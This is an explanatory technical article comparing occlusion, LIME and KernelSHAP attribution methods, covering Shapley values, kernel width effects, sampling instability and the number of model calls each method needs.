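# LIME and KernelSHAP compared with occlusion: computational cost and faithfulness

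## Explaining a prediction by removing parts of the input

LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input an attribution score, a number for how much that part raised or lowered the model's output. The input might be a film review, a photograph or a row of a table. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave the example of a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. Sneezing and headache receive positive scores, and the absence of fatigue receives a negative one. A doctor can check these scores against her knowledge of flu before she acts on the prediction.

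LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion all treat the model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) contrasts this with white-box explanation, which also uses the model's internal structure. White-box methods can require very little computation. For example, a gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input value, takes one backward pass through a neural network. But a customer who uses a closed language model through a company's programming interface has no access to gradients, as *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) points out. The customer could ask the model to explain its answer, but *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) objects that such a rationale justifies the answer without isolating the inputs that influenced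 it. The remaining option is to alter the input, run the model again and compare the outputs. Each run is one model call, and the computation needed for an explanation depends mostly on the number of calls.

### Units, replacement rule and output

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods within one framework. Each method simulates removing parts of the input, and three choices specify it completely: how to remove a part, which model behaviour to track, and how to summarise the results as scores. Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP differ most in how they summarise the results. The other two choices, and how the input is divided into parts, come before this step and affect the scores with all three methods.

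Units are the parts of the input that receive scores: words, sentences or whole documents in text, regions in images, and columns in tables. They need not be the variables the model computes on. A text classifier may use embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that readers can't interpret, while the explanation scores words. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues scored super-pixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. Larger units require far fewer calls to the model but produce a coarser map. Removing pixels one by one can take several hours per image, according to *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), and using squares of 10 by 10 pixels cuts the number of calls by a factor of 100. For an image 224 pixels wide and high, this reduces the calls from about 50,000 to about 500. *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper on a gradient-based method, includes occlusion maps of one picture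 made with masks from 10 to 90 pixels wide, where 35 pixels is preferred as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. This choice is based on how the map looks, and a different size might suit another picture.

The replacement rule determines what stands in for a removed unit. Most models need a complete input, so one cannot simply leave out a table column. Covert and colleagues list the substitutes in use, including zeros, a default value such as grey, a blurred version of the region, the output of a generative model, and values drawn from other rows of the data. In text, one can also delete the word. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, argue that the usual rules for text often leave ungrammatical sentences, and they instead sample likely replacements from a language model. A similar problem arises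 beyond text, since any crude substitute can produce an input unlike those the model was trained on.

Finally, the analyst must choose which output to track. For a classifier, this is usually the probability of the predicted class or its logit, the raw score that the model converts into that probability. For a language model, it can be the log-probability of a generated token, as in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026). An analyst can also track the model's error against the true label, but a unit's score then reflects how much it reduces that error rather than how much it raises the output.

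### Coalitions and the value function

These choices define a function on sets. The full set of units is $N = \{1, \dots, d\}$. A coalition $S$ is the set of units left in place in one altered input, and the value function $v(S)$ is the model's output on that input. So $v(N)$ is the output on the original input, and $v(\emptyset)$ is the output when the replacement rule has filled every position. The terms come from cooperative game theory, where the units are players and $v(S)$ is what a group of players earns together. There are $2^d$ coalitions. An attribution method evaluates some of them and condenses the results into $d$ scores.

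The replacement rule is part of $v$, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show how much it can affect the attributions, using a model that multiplies two numbers. Both inputs equal 1, so the output is 1. If any removed input is replaced with 0, removing either one lowers the output to 0, and the two receive equal credit. If the first input is instead replaced with 1 and the second with 0, removing the first changes nothing, and the second receives all the credit. Both answers are valid because each compares the prediction with a different starting point.

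If removed units are replaced with values drawn at random from other data, $v(S)$ is an average over many draws, and evaluating one coalition can take many model calls. The values may be drawn independently of the remaining units or conditional on them. For example, a replacement for a patient's weight might come from any patient, or only from patients of the same height. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree in general only when the features are statistically independent, which real features seldom are.

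### Occlusion

Occlusion, also called leave-one-out, removes each unit on its own and records the change. The score of unit $i$ is the output on the full input minus the output with unit $i$ removed:

$$a_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Suppose a sentiment model gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and 0.65 after the word "superb" is removed. Occlusion scores the word 0.25, the drop in probability. A negative score means that removing a unit raised the output. With a fixed replacement, occlusion calls the model once on the original input and once with each of the $d$ units removed. This takes $d + 1$ calls, or 51 for a 50-word review. Occlusion uses no random sampling, so a second run on a deterministic model gives the same scores.

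Papers on images usually trace the method to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), which tested whether an image classifier locates the object in a picture or relies on its surroundings. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the picture and mapped the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball stayed visible, the classifier's top prediction became "tennis ball". Subtracting the mapped probability from the probability on the uncovered picture gives the score above. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) finds the same technique in a 2008 paper by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, who already used it to explain individual predictions.

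The usual reference for text is *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016). They erased words from film reviews and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood that three recurrent neural networks gave to the correct sentiment label. Unlike the formula above, their scores use the correct label, whatever the model predicted, and are averaged over all test examples that contain the word. "Masterpiece" had the highest score for two of the three networks. The negative scores were perhaps more useful, since they identified words that had misled a model. For example, a network gave the correct label a higher likelihood when "shame" was erased from a favourable review of a film that "evokes shame among all who are party to it".

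Removing units one at a time can underestimate their importance. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "masterpiece", and either word is enough for the model's prediction. Removing one word leaves the prediction unchanged, so both words score zero, even though the output would drop sharply if both were removed. Covert and colleagues describe this as a general risk for groups of correlated features. Removing units one at a time can also overstate their importance. In the multiplying model, when zeros replace the removed units, removing either unit reduces the output from 1 to 0. Each unit therefore scores 1, and the scores add up to 2 although the original output is only 1.

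### The Shapley value

Both problems come from looking at each unit in a single context, the one in which all the others are present. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing the earnings of a group among its members, looks at every context. Start with no units in place and add them in random order. Note how much the output changes when unit $i$ arrives, and average that change over all possible orders. As a formula:

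$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the change that unit $i$ makes when it joins coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$ in a random order. Occlusion uses only the change when $i$ joins last, which has a weight of $1/d$ in the Shapley formula.

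In the review with two interchangeable words, the word added first makes the whole difference to the prediction. Each word comes first in half the orders, so they split the credit equally. The multiplying model also produces an equal split, but there the credit in each order goes to the unit added second. The totals are now right in both cases. However, the Shapley value gives the same pair of scores in both, so the scores don't show whether the units are interchangeable or indispensable. Occlusion did distinguish the two cases, because it gave zeros to the interchangeable words and full scores to the indispensable units.

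Four axioms single out the Shapley value among all ways of turning $v$ into scores:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the whole change in output between the empty input and the full one.
- Symmetry: two units that make the same difference to every coalition containing neither of them receive the same score.
- Dummy: a unit that makes no difference to any coalition receives zero.
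- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

Covert and colleagues point out that occlusion satisfies all of the Shapley axioms except efficiency, which requires the scores to add up to the total being explained. The axiomatic case for preferring Shapley values therefore depends heavily on whether the user needs that property. Someone dividing a predicted credit risk among the columns of an application does, but someone looking for the single sentence whose removal would change the answer most may not.

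Shapley values appealed to people who explain models because they offered an alternative to choosing formulas by taste. Sarpong and Commey note that Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already treated individual predictions as games and proposed sampling to avoid listing every subset. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, then showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction as a sum of one term per unit. They proved that, within this class, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The terms must add up to the model's output, a unit missing from the input must score zero, and a unit's score must not fall if the model changes so that the unit contributes at least as much as before in every context, a condition called consistency. However, the theorem takes the value function as given, so two analysts with different replacement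 rules define different games, and each gets a unique answer that may contradict the other's.

The exact calculation needs all $2^d$ coalitions of $d$ units. For 20 units, that is 1,048,576 coalitions, while occlusion needs 21 model calls. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit of the exact calculation at about 20 units.

### Where LIME and KernelSHAP came from, and a confusion of names

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed LIME in 2016 to explain any classifier by fitting a simple linear model to its outputs on randomly altered copies of the input. A year later, Lundberg and Lee showed that the same kind of regression recovers Shapley values if the copies are weighted in a particular way, and named this method KernelSHAP. In practice, both methods sample far fewer than the $2^d$ possible subsets of the $d$ input features.

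LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion all alter, or perturb, the input, so each can be called a "perturbation method", but authors use the term inconsistently. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) applies it to occlusion, LIME and RISE, a method that averages outputs over thousands of random masks. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* writes "Perturbation/Occlusion-based methods" as if the two words were synonyms, but the number of evaluations it then gives, one per pixel, applies only to occlusion. *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020), a review, includes Shapley sampling in a section headed "Perturbation based methods - Occlusion". *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) uses "occlusion" broadly instead, treating Shapley attribution as a form of occlusion with many more patterns.

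The number of model calls and the accuracy of the scores depend on whether a method removes one unit of the input at a time or many at once. When it removes one at a time, the number of units determines the number of calls. A method that removes many at once has exponentially many coalitions to choose from, so someone has to decide how many to sample, and the scores depend on which coalitions are in the sample. Claims that perturbation methods are slow, or that they did well in some test, are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind the author ran.

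### Faithfulness and plausibility

LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion can give different sets of scores for the same prediction. Most of this literature judges between them by faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two extreme cases. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. An explanation made by asking people which words guided their own judgement, then presenting their answers as the model's reasons, would be entirely plausible but have nothing to do with the model.

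In Jacovi and Goldberg's main example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust reasons that played no part in the prediction, and they suggest that this may be the worst case. Explanations that are faithful but implausible are also common, and are easier to misread. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy, and LIME gave the highest scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host". These words have no obvious connection to religion, but "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those belonged to "Atheism", so the classifier had good reason to use it. A reader therefore cannot tell from a strange explanation alone whether the explainer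 is bad or the model is strange.

For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. They also exclude human-provided correct labels, since a method should explain a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. Improved performance by users is weak evidence of faithfulness too. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights are unrelated to its reasoning. Lundberg and Lee had offered agreement with human intuition as evidence for their method, and Jacovi and Goldberg cite that paper among those that blur the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness.

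Jacovi and Goldberg also advise judging faithfulness by degree, for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than as yes or no. An explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it is always possible to find an input on which it fails. There is no agreed formula for measuring the degree of faithfulness, and researchers rely on tests that make their own assumptions. A common test for attribution scores removes the highest-scored parts of the input and checks whether the prediction changes. They trace this test to the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently, which two interchangeable words in a film review are enough to violate.

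## How LIME and KernelSHAP turn altered inputs into scores

LIME and KernelSHAP both look for the linear formula whose results come closest to the model's outputs on many altered copies of the input:

$$g(z) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 z_1 + \dots + \beta_d z_d$$

In each copy, $z_i$ is 1 if unit $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, so the list $z$, or mask, represents the coalition $S$. The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the score of unit $i$, and the constant $\beta_0$ is the formula's result when every unit is missing. The methods differ in which copies they draw, how they weight each copy in the fit, and whether the scores must add up to a fixed total.

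### A text of four words

Suppose a text consists of four words, A, B, C and D. The model's output is the sum of two parts: 0.6 if at least one of A, B and C is present, and 0.2 if D is present. A, B and C might be three words of praise, any one of which is enough to mark a review as favourable. The output is 0.8 for the full text and 0 for the empty text.

Occlusion gives A, B and C scores of 0, because removing one leaves the other two in place, and gives D a score of 0.2. The exact Shapley values are 0.2 for all four words. Whichever of A, B and C is added first raises the output by 0.6, and each comes first among the three in a third of the orders. D raises the output by 0.2 whenever it is added.

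If we fit the linear formula to all 16 coalitions and count each equally, each word's coefficient is the average change in output when that word joins. This is because every word is present in half the coalitions, in all combinations with the others. A adds 0.6 when B and C are both missing, which happens in a quarter of cases, and otherwise adds nothing, so it scores 0.15. B and C also score 0.15, and D scores 0.2.

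The formula does not fit the model very well, accounting for 54 per cent of the variance in its output across the 16 coalitions. With its constant of 0.3, the formula gives 0.3 for the empty text, where the model gives 0, and 0.95 for the full text, where the model gives 0.8. A linear formula cannot match an output that jumps to 0.6 with the first word of praise and then stays flat.

### LIME for text

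*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the standard LIME software alters a text. The software treats each distinct word as one unit, so deleting "good" removes every occurrence of it. To make an altered copy, it picks a number uniformly at random from 1 to $d$, the number of distinct words in the text, and deletes that many distinct words at random. It then runs the model on the remaining text. By default, it makes 5,000 copies.

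Each copy gets a weight that depends on how close it is to the original:

$$\pi(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(\mathbf{1}, z)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is the mask of the full text, $D$ is a distance and $\nu$ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. For text, $D$ is the cosine distance between the two masks, which equals $1 - \sqrt{1 - r/d}$ when $r$ of the $d$ words are missing, so only the number of deletions matters. At the default width of 0.25, a copy of the four-word text has a weight of 0.87 with one word missing, 0.50 with two, 0.14 with three and 0.0003 when it is empty.

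The last step is a weighted regression. With $n$ copies, LIME chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(z_k)\,\bigl(v(z_k) - g(z_k)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(\beta)$$

The sum measures how badly the formula fits the model near the original input, and $\Omega$ penalizes complicated formulas. Ribeiro and colleagues kept explanations short by using the penalty to rule out any formula with more than $K$ non-zero coefficients. Finding the best such formula exactly takes too much computation, so they chose $K$ units with the lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then fitted the coefficients of those units by least squares. The standard software instead uses ridge regression for the final fit, with a penalty of $\lambda \sum_i \beta_i^2$ that pulls all coefficients towards zero without removing any. An optional selection step can still limit the number of words shown.

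A short list can mislead. In the equally weighted fit to the four-word text, setting $K = 1$ would leave only D, with its score of 0.2, and omit the three words that together supply most of the output.

With thousands of copies and a few dozen words, Mardaoui and Garreau point out, the ridge penalty is small enough to ignore. The solution is then ordinary weighted least squares:

$$\hat\beta = (Z^\top W Z)^{-1} Z^\top W y$$

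Each row of $Z$ contains a 1 for the constant, followed by the mask for one copy. $W$ has the weights on its diagonal, and $y$ lists the model's outputs. For the four-word text, with the default width and unlimited copies, this gives 0.06 each for A, B and C and 0.21 for D. A very wide kernel, which weights all the copies equally, gives 0.24, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.26. These differ from the scores of 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.2 from the fit to all 16 coalitions because the software does not draw every coalition equally often. For example, it deletes the whole text in a quarter of its draws.

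D scores 0.01 more than its true effect of 0.2. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations, and that when a model only detects one word, LIME gives that word the whole score. So the part of the output that depends on D contributes exactly 0.2 to D's score, and the extra 0.01 must come from the part that D does not affect. In LIME's weighted copies, D's presence is not independent of the other words, and some of the jump that the straight line fails to fit ends up in D's coefficient. LIME for text therefore violates the dummy axiom, though only slightly at the default width.

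In theory, LIME mostly behaves as expected on simple models. Mardaoui and Garreau found that when a decision tree looks for particular words, LIME gives those words large scores and the rest scores near zero. Their predictions agreed with the results of 100 runs of LIME on a 35-word restaurant review.

### LIME for images and tables

For images, the software first divides the picture into super-pixels. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) describes the remaining steps. The software independently keeps each super-pixel with probability 1/2, so every mask is equally likely and a typical copy is missing about half the picture. It fills each gap with a reference value, such as the region's average colour. The kernel uses the straight-line distance between the copy's mask and the full picture's mask. The square of this distance is the number of missing super-pixels, $r$, so the copy's weight is $e^{-r/\sigma^2}$,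 where $\sigma$ is again the kernel width. Ridge regression then produces the scores.

Tabular data needs a different definition of "missing" because a column always holds some value. Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022), in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*, explain that LIME divides the range of each column into bins that hold equal shares of the training data. It then generates new rows and sets $z_i$ to 1 if the new value of column $i$ falls in the same bin as the original, and to 0 otherwise. If a loan applicant is 42 and her bin runs from 35 to 50, a generated row with age 47 counts as unchanged, although the model receives a different number. The coefficient for age therefore describes the effect of leaving the bin and can hide changes in the model's output within it.

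The choice of units also limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No set of super-pixels explains this, because the tone covers the whole picture. They also warn that a linear formula may not be faithful if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. In the four-word example, this check would at least show that the equally weighted formula leaves almost half the variance unexplained.

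### What the kernel width does

The kernel width determines which question LIME answers. The four-word text shows this most clearly with the weights from the image version, $e^{-r/\sigma^2}$, applied to all 16 coalitions and with no penalty. D scores 0.2 at every width. A scores

$$0.6\,q^2, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{1/\sigma^2}}$$

where $q$ is the weighted share of copies in which a given word is missing. A changes the output only when B and C are both missing, and $q^2$ is the weighted share of copies in which they are. With an infinitely wide kernel, $q$ is one half and A scores 0.15. The score falls to 0.115 at a width of 2, 0.043 at a width of 1 and 0.0002 at a width of 0.5. As the kernel narrows around the full input, LIME's scores approach those of occlusion, 0, 0, 0 and 0.2.

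For any model, the coefficients likewise converge to the occlusion scores as $\sigma$ shrinks to 0. The full input always has weight 1. Let $w_1$ be the weight of a copy with one unit missing and $w_2$ the weight of a copy with two missing. A linear formula has $d + 1$ coefficients, just enough to match the model exactly on the full input and on the $d$ copies with one unit missing. The formula that does so has $\beta_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$, which is the occlusion score. It makes errors only on copies with two or more units missing, so its total weighted squared error is at most a constant times $w_2$. The best-fitting formula's total is no larger. Its squared error on a copy with one unit missing has weight $w_1$, so that error is at most a constant times $w_2/w_1 = e^{-1/\sigma^2}$. Its squared error on the full input is at most a constant times $w_2$. Both bounds vanish as $\sigma$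 shrinks, so the coefficients converge to the occlusion scores.

With a narrow kernel, LIME's score estimates what would happen if one unit disappeared. A wider kernel averages the unit's effect over more contexts, so the score estimates how much the unit matters on average when many others are missing too. Users may not realise that the software's default kernel width determines which of these effects they are measuring.

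The ridge penalty can prevent LIME from reaching the occlusion scores. LIME's default width for images is 0.25, so a copy with one super-pixel missing has a weight of $e^{-16}$, or about one ten-millionth. If LIME used this width on the 16 coalitions of the four-word text, with the usual $\lambda = 1$ and no penalty on the constant, the penalty would far outweigh the errors on all the altered copies. D would then score about 0.00000002 instead of 0.2.

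Researchers have not found a reliable rule for choosing the width. *BayLIME* (2020), which proposes a Bayesian version of LIME, notes that changing the kernel settings can easily reverse an explanation. Mardaoui and Garreau give an example where the word "came" has a negative score at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The default of 0.25 is not far above the point where the sign changes, and they know of no principled reason for that default. *Green LIME* (2025) still describes the choice of width as under discussion.

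A width that improves the fit can make the scores less stable. *OptiLIME* (2020) ran LIME repeatedly at different widths and found that wider kernels gave more consistent scores but a worse fit to the model. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, measured the fit on five tables of data. LIME's default width for a table with $d$ columns is $0.75\sqrt{d}$, which exceeds 1 when there are two or more columns, and they argue that this is too wide to count as local. For a random forest that classifies wines from 13 measurements, the typical error of LIME's formula was 0.041 at a width of 0.1 and 0.376 at the default of about 2.7. The second error is very large for outputs that are probabilities between 0 and 1. The first is less impressive than it looks, because they measured each error in a neighbourhood matched to the width. A model's output may barely change in a tiny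 neighbourhood, so even a formula with no useful scores could fit well there.

### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee started from LIME's regression and worked out which settings would make it return Shapley values. The answer is a squared error, no penalty, and a weight for each coalition of size $s$ of

$$\pi(s) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\, s\,(d-s)}$$

where $\binom{d}{s}$ is the number of coalitions of that size. LIME's weights fall steadily as units go missing, but these are the same for $s$ units as for $d - s$. Coalitions that are nearly full or nearly empty count most, and those in the middle count least. With four words, a coalition of one or three words has a weight of 1/4 and a pair has 1/8. With 20 units, the weight is 0.05 for a single unit and about 0.000001 for a set of ten.

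Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's kernel does not produce Shapley values. In the four-word example with image-style weights, A's score ranges from 0 to 0.15 as the kernel widens, so no width gives a score of 0.2.

The formula for $\pi(s)$ divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions. Their weight is infinite, so the linear formula must match the model exactly on both. The constant $\beta_0$ is therefore $v(\emptyset)$, and the scores must add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, as the efficiency axiom requires. A program can use this constraint to eliminate one coefficient before fitting the rest. Pelegrina and colleagues describe the simpler option of giving the two coalitions a very large weight, such as a million.

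Correcting the total after an ordinary fit would not have the same effect. The equally weighted fit to the four words gives scores that add up to 0.65 instead of 0.8. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) divide such a gap equally among the units and prove that this always brings the scores closer to the Shapley values overall. Here the correction gives 0.1875 to A, B and C and 0.2375 to D. Together these scores are closer to the Shapley value of 0.2, but D's score has moved further from it.

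The constrained problem has a closed-form solution, which Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write as follows. Draw masks $z$ at random, with probabilities proportional to the kernel weights, and never draw the empty or full mask. Let $A$ be the average of $zz^\top$ and $b$ the average of $z\,(v(z) - v(\emptyset))$. Then

$$\beta = A^{-1}\left(b - \mathbf{1}\,\frac{\mathbf{1}^\top A^{-1} b - v(N) + v(\emptyset)}{\mathbf{1}^\top A^{-1}\mathbf{1}}\right)$$

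The entry $A_{ij}$ is the share of masks that contain both $i$ and $j$, and $A_{ii}$ is always one half. The term $A^{-1}b$ is the fit without the constraint on the total, and the fraction corrects it so that the scores sum to the required total.

The reason why this gives Shapley values is easiest to see by comparing two units $i$ and $j$. The matrix $A$ treats all units alike, so the correction is the same for both and

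$$\beta_i - \beta_j = \frac{b_i - b_j}{A_{ii} - A_{ij}}$$

Coalitions that contain both units, or neither, cancel out of the numerator, leaving the change in output when $i$ replaces $j$ alongside the same other units. A coalition of size $s$ contains $i$ but not $j$ with probability $s(d-s)/(d(d-1))$, and the kernel gives coalitions of size $s$ a total weight of $(d-1)/(s(d-s))$. The product is $1/d$ for every $s$, so each size contributes equally. The difference between two Shapley values is also an average of these swaps in which each size counts equally. KernelSHAP's scores therefore have the same differences as the Shapley values, and because they also have the same total, they must be the Shapley values.

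In the four-word text, A alone gives an output of 0.6 and D alone gives 0.2, so A's output is 0.4 higher. With one of the other two words present, A gives 0.6 and D gives 0.8, so A's output is 0.2 lower. It is also 0.2 lower with both of the other words present. These three differences average to zero, so A and D have equal scores. The same applies to B and C, so the four words share the total of 0.8 equally and each scores 0.2.

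### KernelSHAP with only some of the coalitions

This result requires all $2^d$ coalitions. In practice, KernelSHAP uses a sample, and its scores depend on which coalitions the sample contains. Suppose the sample contains the empty and full texts and every coalition of one or three words, but none of the six pairs. The comparison of A with D then has only two parts, 0.4 and −0.2, which average to 0.1. The fit returns 0.225 for A, B and C and 0.125 for D. Adding the six pairs restores 0.2 for every word.

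| Method | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| LIME for text, default width, unlimited copies | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Linear fit, equal weights, all 16 coalitions | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| KernelSHAP, all 16 coalitions | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| KernelSHAP without the pairs | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0.8 |

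Even with 10 of the 16 coalitions, the incomplete sample makes D the least important word, though D is the only word whose removal changes the output. The scores still add up to exactly 0.8 because the constraint holds for any sample, so a correct total is not evidence that the individual scores are correct.

KernelSHAP normally draws its coalitions at random. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (Olsen and Jullum, 2024) describes a two-step procedure that avoids listing every coalition. It first draws a size $s$, with probability proportional to $1/(s(d-s))$, and then picks $s$ of the $d$ units at random. Because this sampling already accounts for the kernel's weights, every draw counts equally in the regression. With 20 units, about 15 per cent of the draws leave out exactly one unit, compared with 5 per cent under LIME's rule for text and about 0.002 per cent under its coin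 flips for images.

LIME and KernelSHAP may also use different replacement rules. According to *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), LIME for images replaces missing values with default values, while KernelSHAP draws them from other data. With 100 rows of background data, for example, KernelSHAP makes 100 model calls for each coalition. Comparing the two methods at an equal number of coalitions may therefore give KernelSHAP many times more model calls.

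The regression adds little computation when the same sample of coalitions is used for many predictions. Pelegrina and colleagues note that the matrix that turns outputs into scores depends only on the masks and weights. A program can therefore compute the matrix once and reuse it for every row of a table, with only the model's outputs computed again for each row.

### Why repeated runs give different scores

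Each run of LIME or KernelSHAP usually draws a different random sample, so the scores vary between runs even if the model and input stay the same. Three very small runs of KernelSHAP on the four-word text show how. Each run calls the model on the empty text, the full text and three other coalitions, for a total of five calls, the same number as occlusion needs.

Suppose the first run draws three coalitions, containing only A, only B and only D. Their outputs are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, and the scores must sum to 0.8, so C receives −0.6. The second run draws only B, only C and only D, so A receives −0.6. The third run draws the three coalitions that lack only A, only B or only C. All three outputs are 0.8, so A, B and C receive 0 and D receives 0.8. The linear formula fits its sample perfectly in every run, so checking the fit would not reveal the problem. A, B and C play identical roles in the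 model, so the differences between their scores come entirely from the draws.

Larger samples reduce this variation, at a rate that theory can partly predict. Covert and Lee ran KernelSHAP 250 times on one prediction from a census dataset and compared the results with the true Shapley values. Almost all of the error was variation between runs rather than a consistent tendency to score too high or too low. Averaging many runs would therefore have given scores close to the true values, although a single run might not.

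Olsen and Jullum identify another source of variation. KernelSHAP samples coalitions with replacement, so it can draw the same coalition several times, and each draw counts in the fit. Two runs can draw exactly the same set of coalitions and still return different scores, because the random number of repeats gives the coalitions different weights in each run.

LIME's scores can vary for the same reasons, and a narrow kernel makes the problem much worse. Tan and colleagues found that with images the kernel's weighting is a main cause of the instability, although Ribeiro and colleagues had written that it makes LIME fairly robust to sampling noise by giving distant copies little weight. With 20 super-pixels, the chance that a coin-flip mask leaves out at most one of them is about 2 in 100,000, so a run of 2,000 copies will probably contain no such mask. At the default width, each further missing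 super-pixel divides a copy's weight by about nine million. The few copies closest to the original therefore outweigh all the others combined, and these few differ from run to run. Even their weights are tiny compared with the ridge penalty, which pulls all the scores towards zero, so the ranking depends on very small differences between scores.

To measure the effect, Tan and colleagues explained a standard image classifier's predictions on 100 photographs, using ten random seeds for each. They compared the 20 highest-scored super-pixels from each pair of runs using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of super-pixels in both lists by the number in either. At the default width, the index was only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 copies, so two lists shared about 11 of their 20 super-pixels. If a picture had 40 super-pixels, two lists chosen at random would share 10 on average.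 The linear formula also explained almost none of the variation in the model's output.

Further tests supported their explanation. LIME became more stable at narrow widths when they weighted all copies equally, and slightly more stable when they removed the ridge penalty. Neither change made much difference at widths of 1 and 5. The original width is therefore a poor choice for images. A wider kernel gives more stable scores, but partly because it gives more weight to heavily altered copies, which makes the scores less specific to the model's behavior near the original image.

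A user can make the scores repeatable by fixing the random seed, so that the program draws the same copies every time. This hides the variation but does not make the scores more accurate, since another seed would have produced different ones. Covert and Lee instead estimate the variation while KernelSHAP is running. They compute several sets of scores from small parts of the sample and use the disagreement between them to put confidence intervals on the final scores. This takes almost no extra time because it reuses outputs the model has already produced.

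## What theory says about accuracy and the number of model calls

Occlusion makes $d + 1$ model calls for $d$ units, while LIME and KernelSHAP make as many calls as the user's budget allows.

The figure of $2^d$ model calls sometimes quoted for KernelSHAP applies to computing the exact value that KernelSHAP estimates. KernelSHAP itself can run on 200 units with 500 calls, though the scores may be poor. Computing the exact value can also take more or fewer than $2^d$ calls, depending on the program. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*, part of the documentation for a PyTorch explanation library, lists the number of calls for its exact Shapley method as the number of features times the factorial of that number, because the method goes through every order of the features. For 10 features, that is 36,288,000 calls, although only 1,024 different coalitions exist.

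### Default budgets

Many users never set the number of samples (altered copies of the input), so library defaults matter. LIME's documentation gives a default of 5,000 samples for text and tables and 1,000 for images. The SHAP library's automatic setting for KernelSHAP is $2d + 2048$. Captum's source code uses only 25 for both *KernelShap* and LIME, although the accompanying descriptions give 50.

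| Method and default | 10 units | 20 units | 200 units | 2,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 11 | 21 | 201 | 2,001 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | about $10^{60}$ | about $10^{602}$ |
| LIME library, text and tables | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| LIME library, images | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| KernelSHAP in the SHAP library | 1,024 | 2,088 | 2,448 | 6,048 |
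| LIME or KernelSHAP in Captum | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

With 10 units, SHAP's formula gives 2,068 samples, more than the 1,024 possible coalitions, so the library can run every coalition and return exact values.

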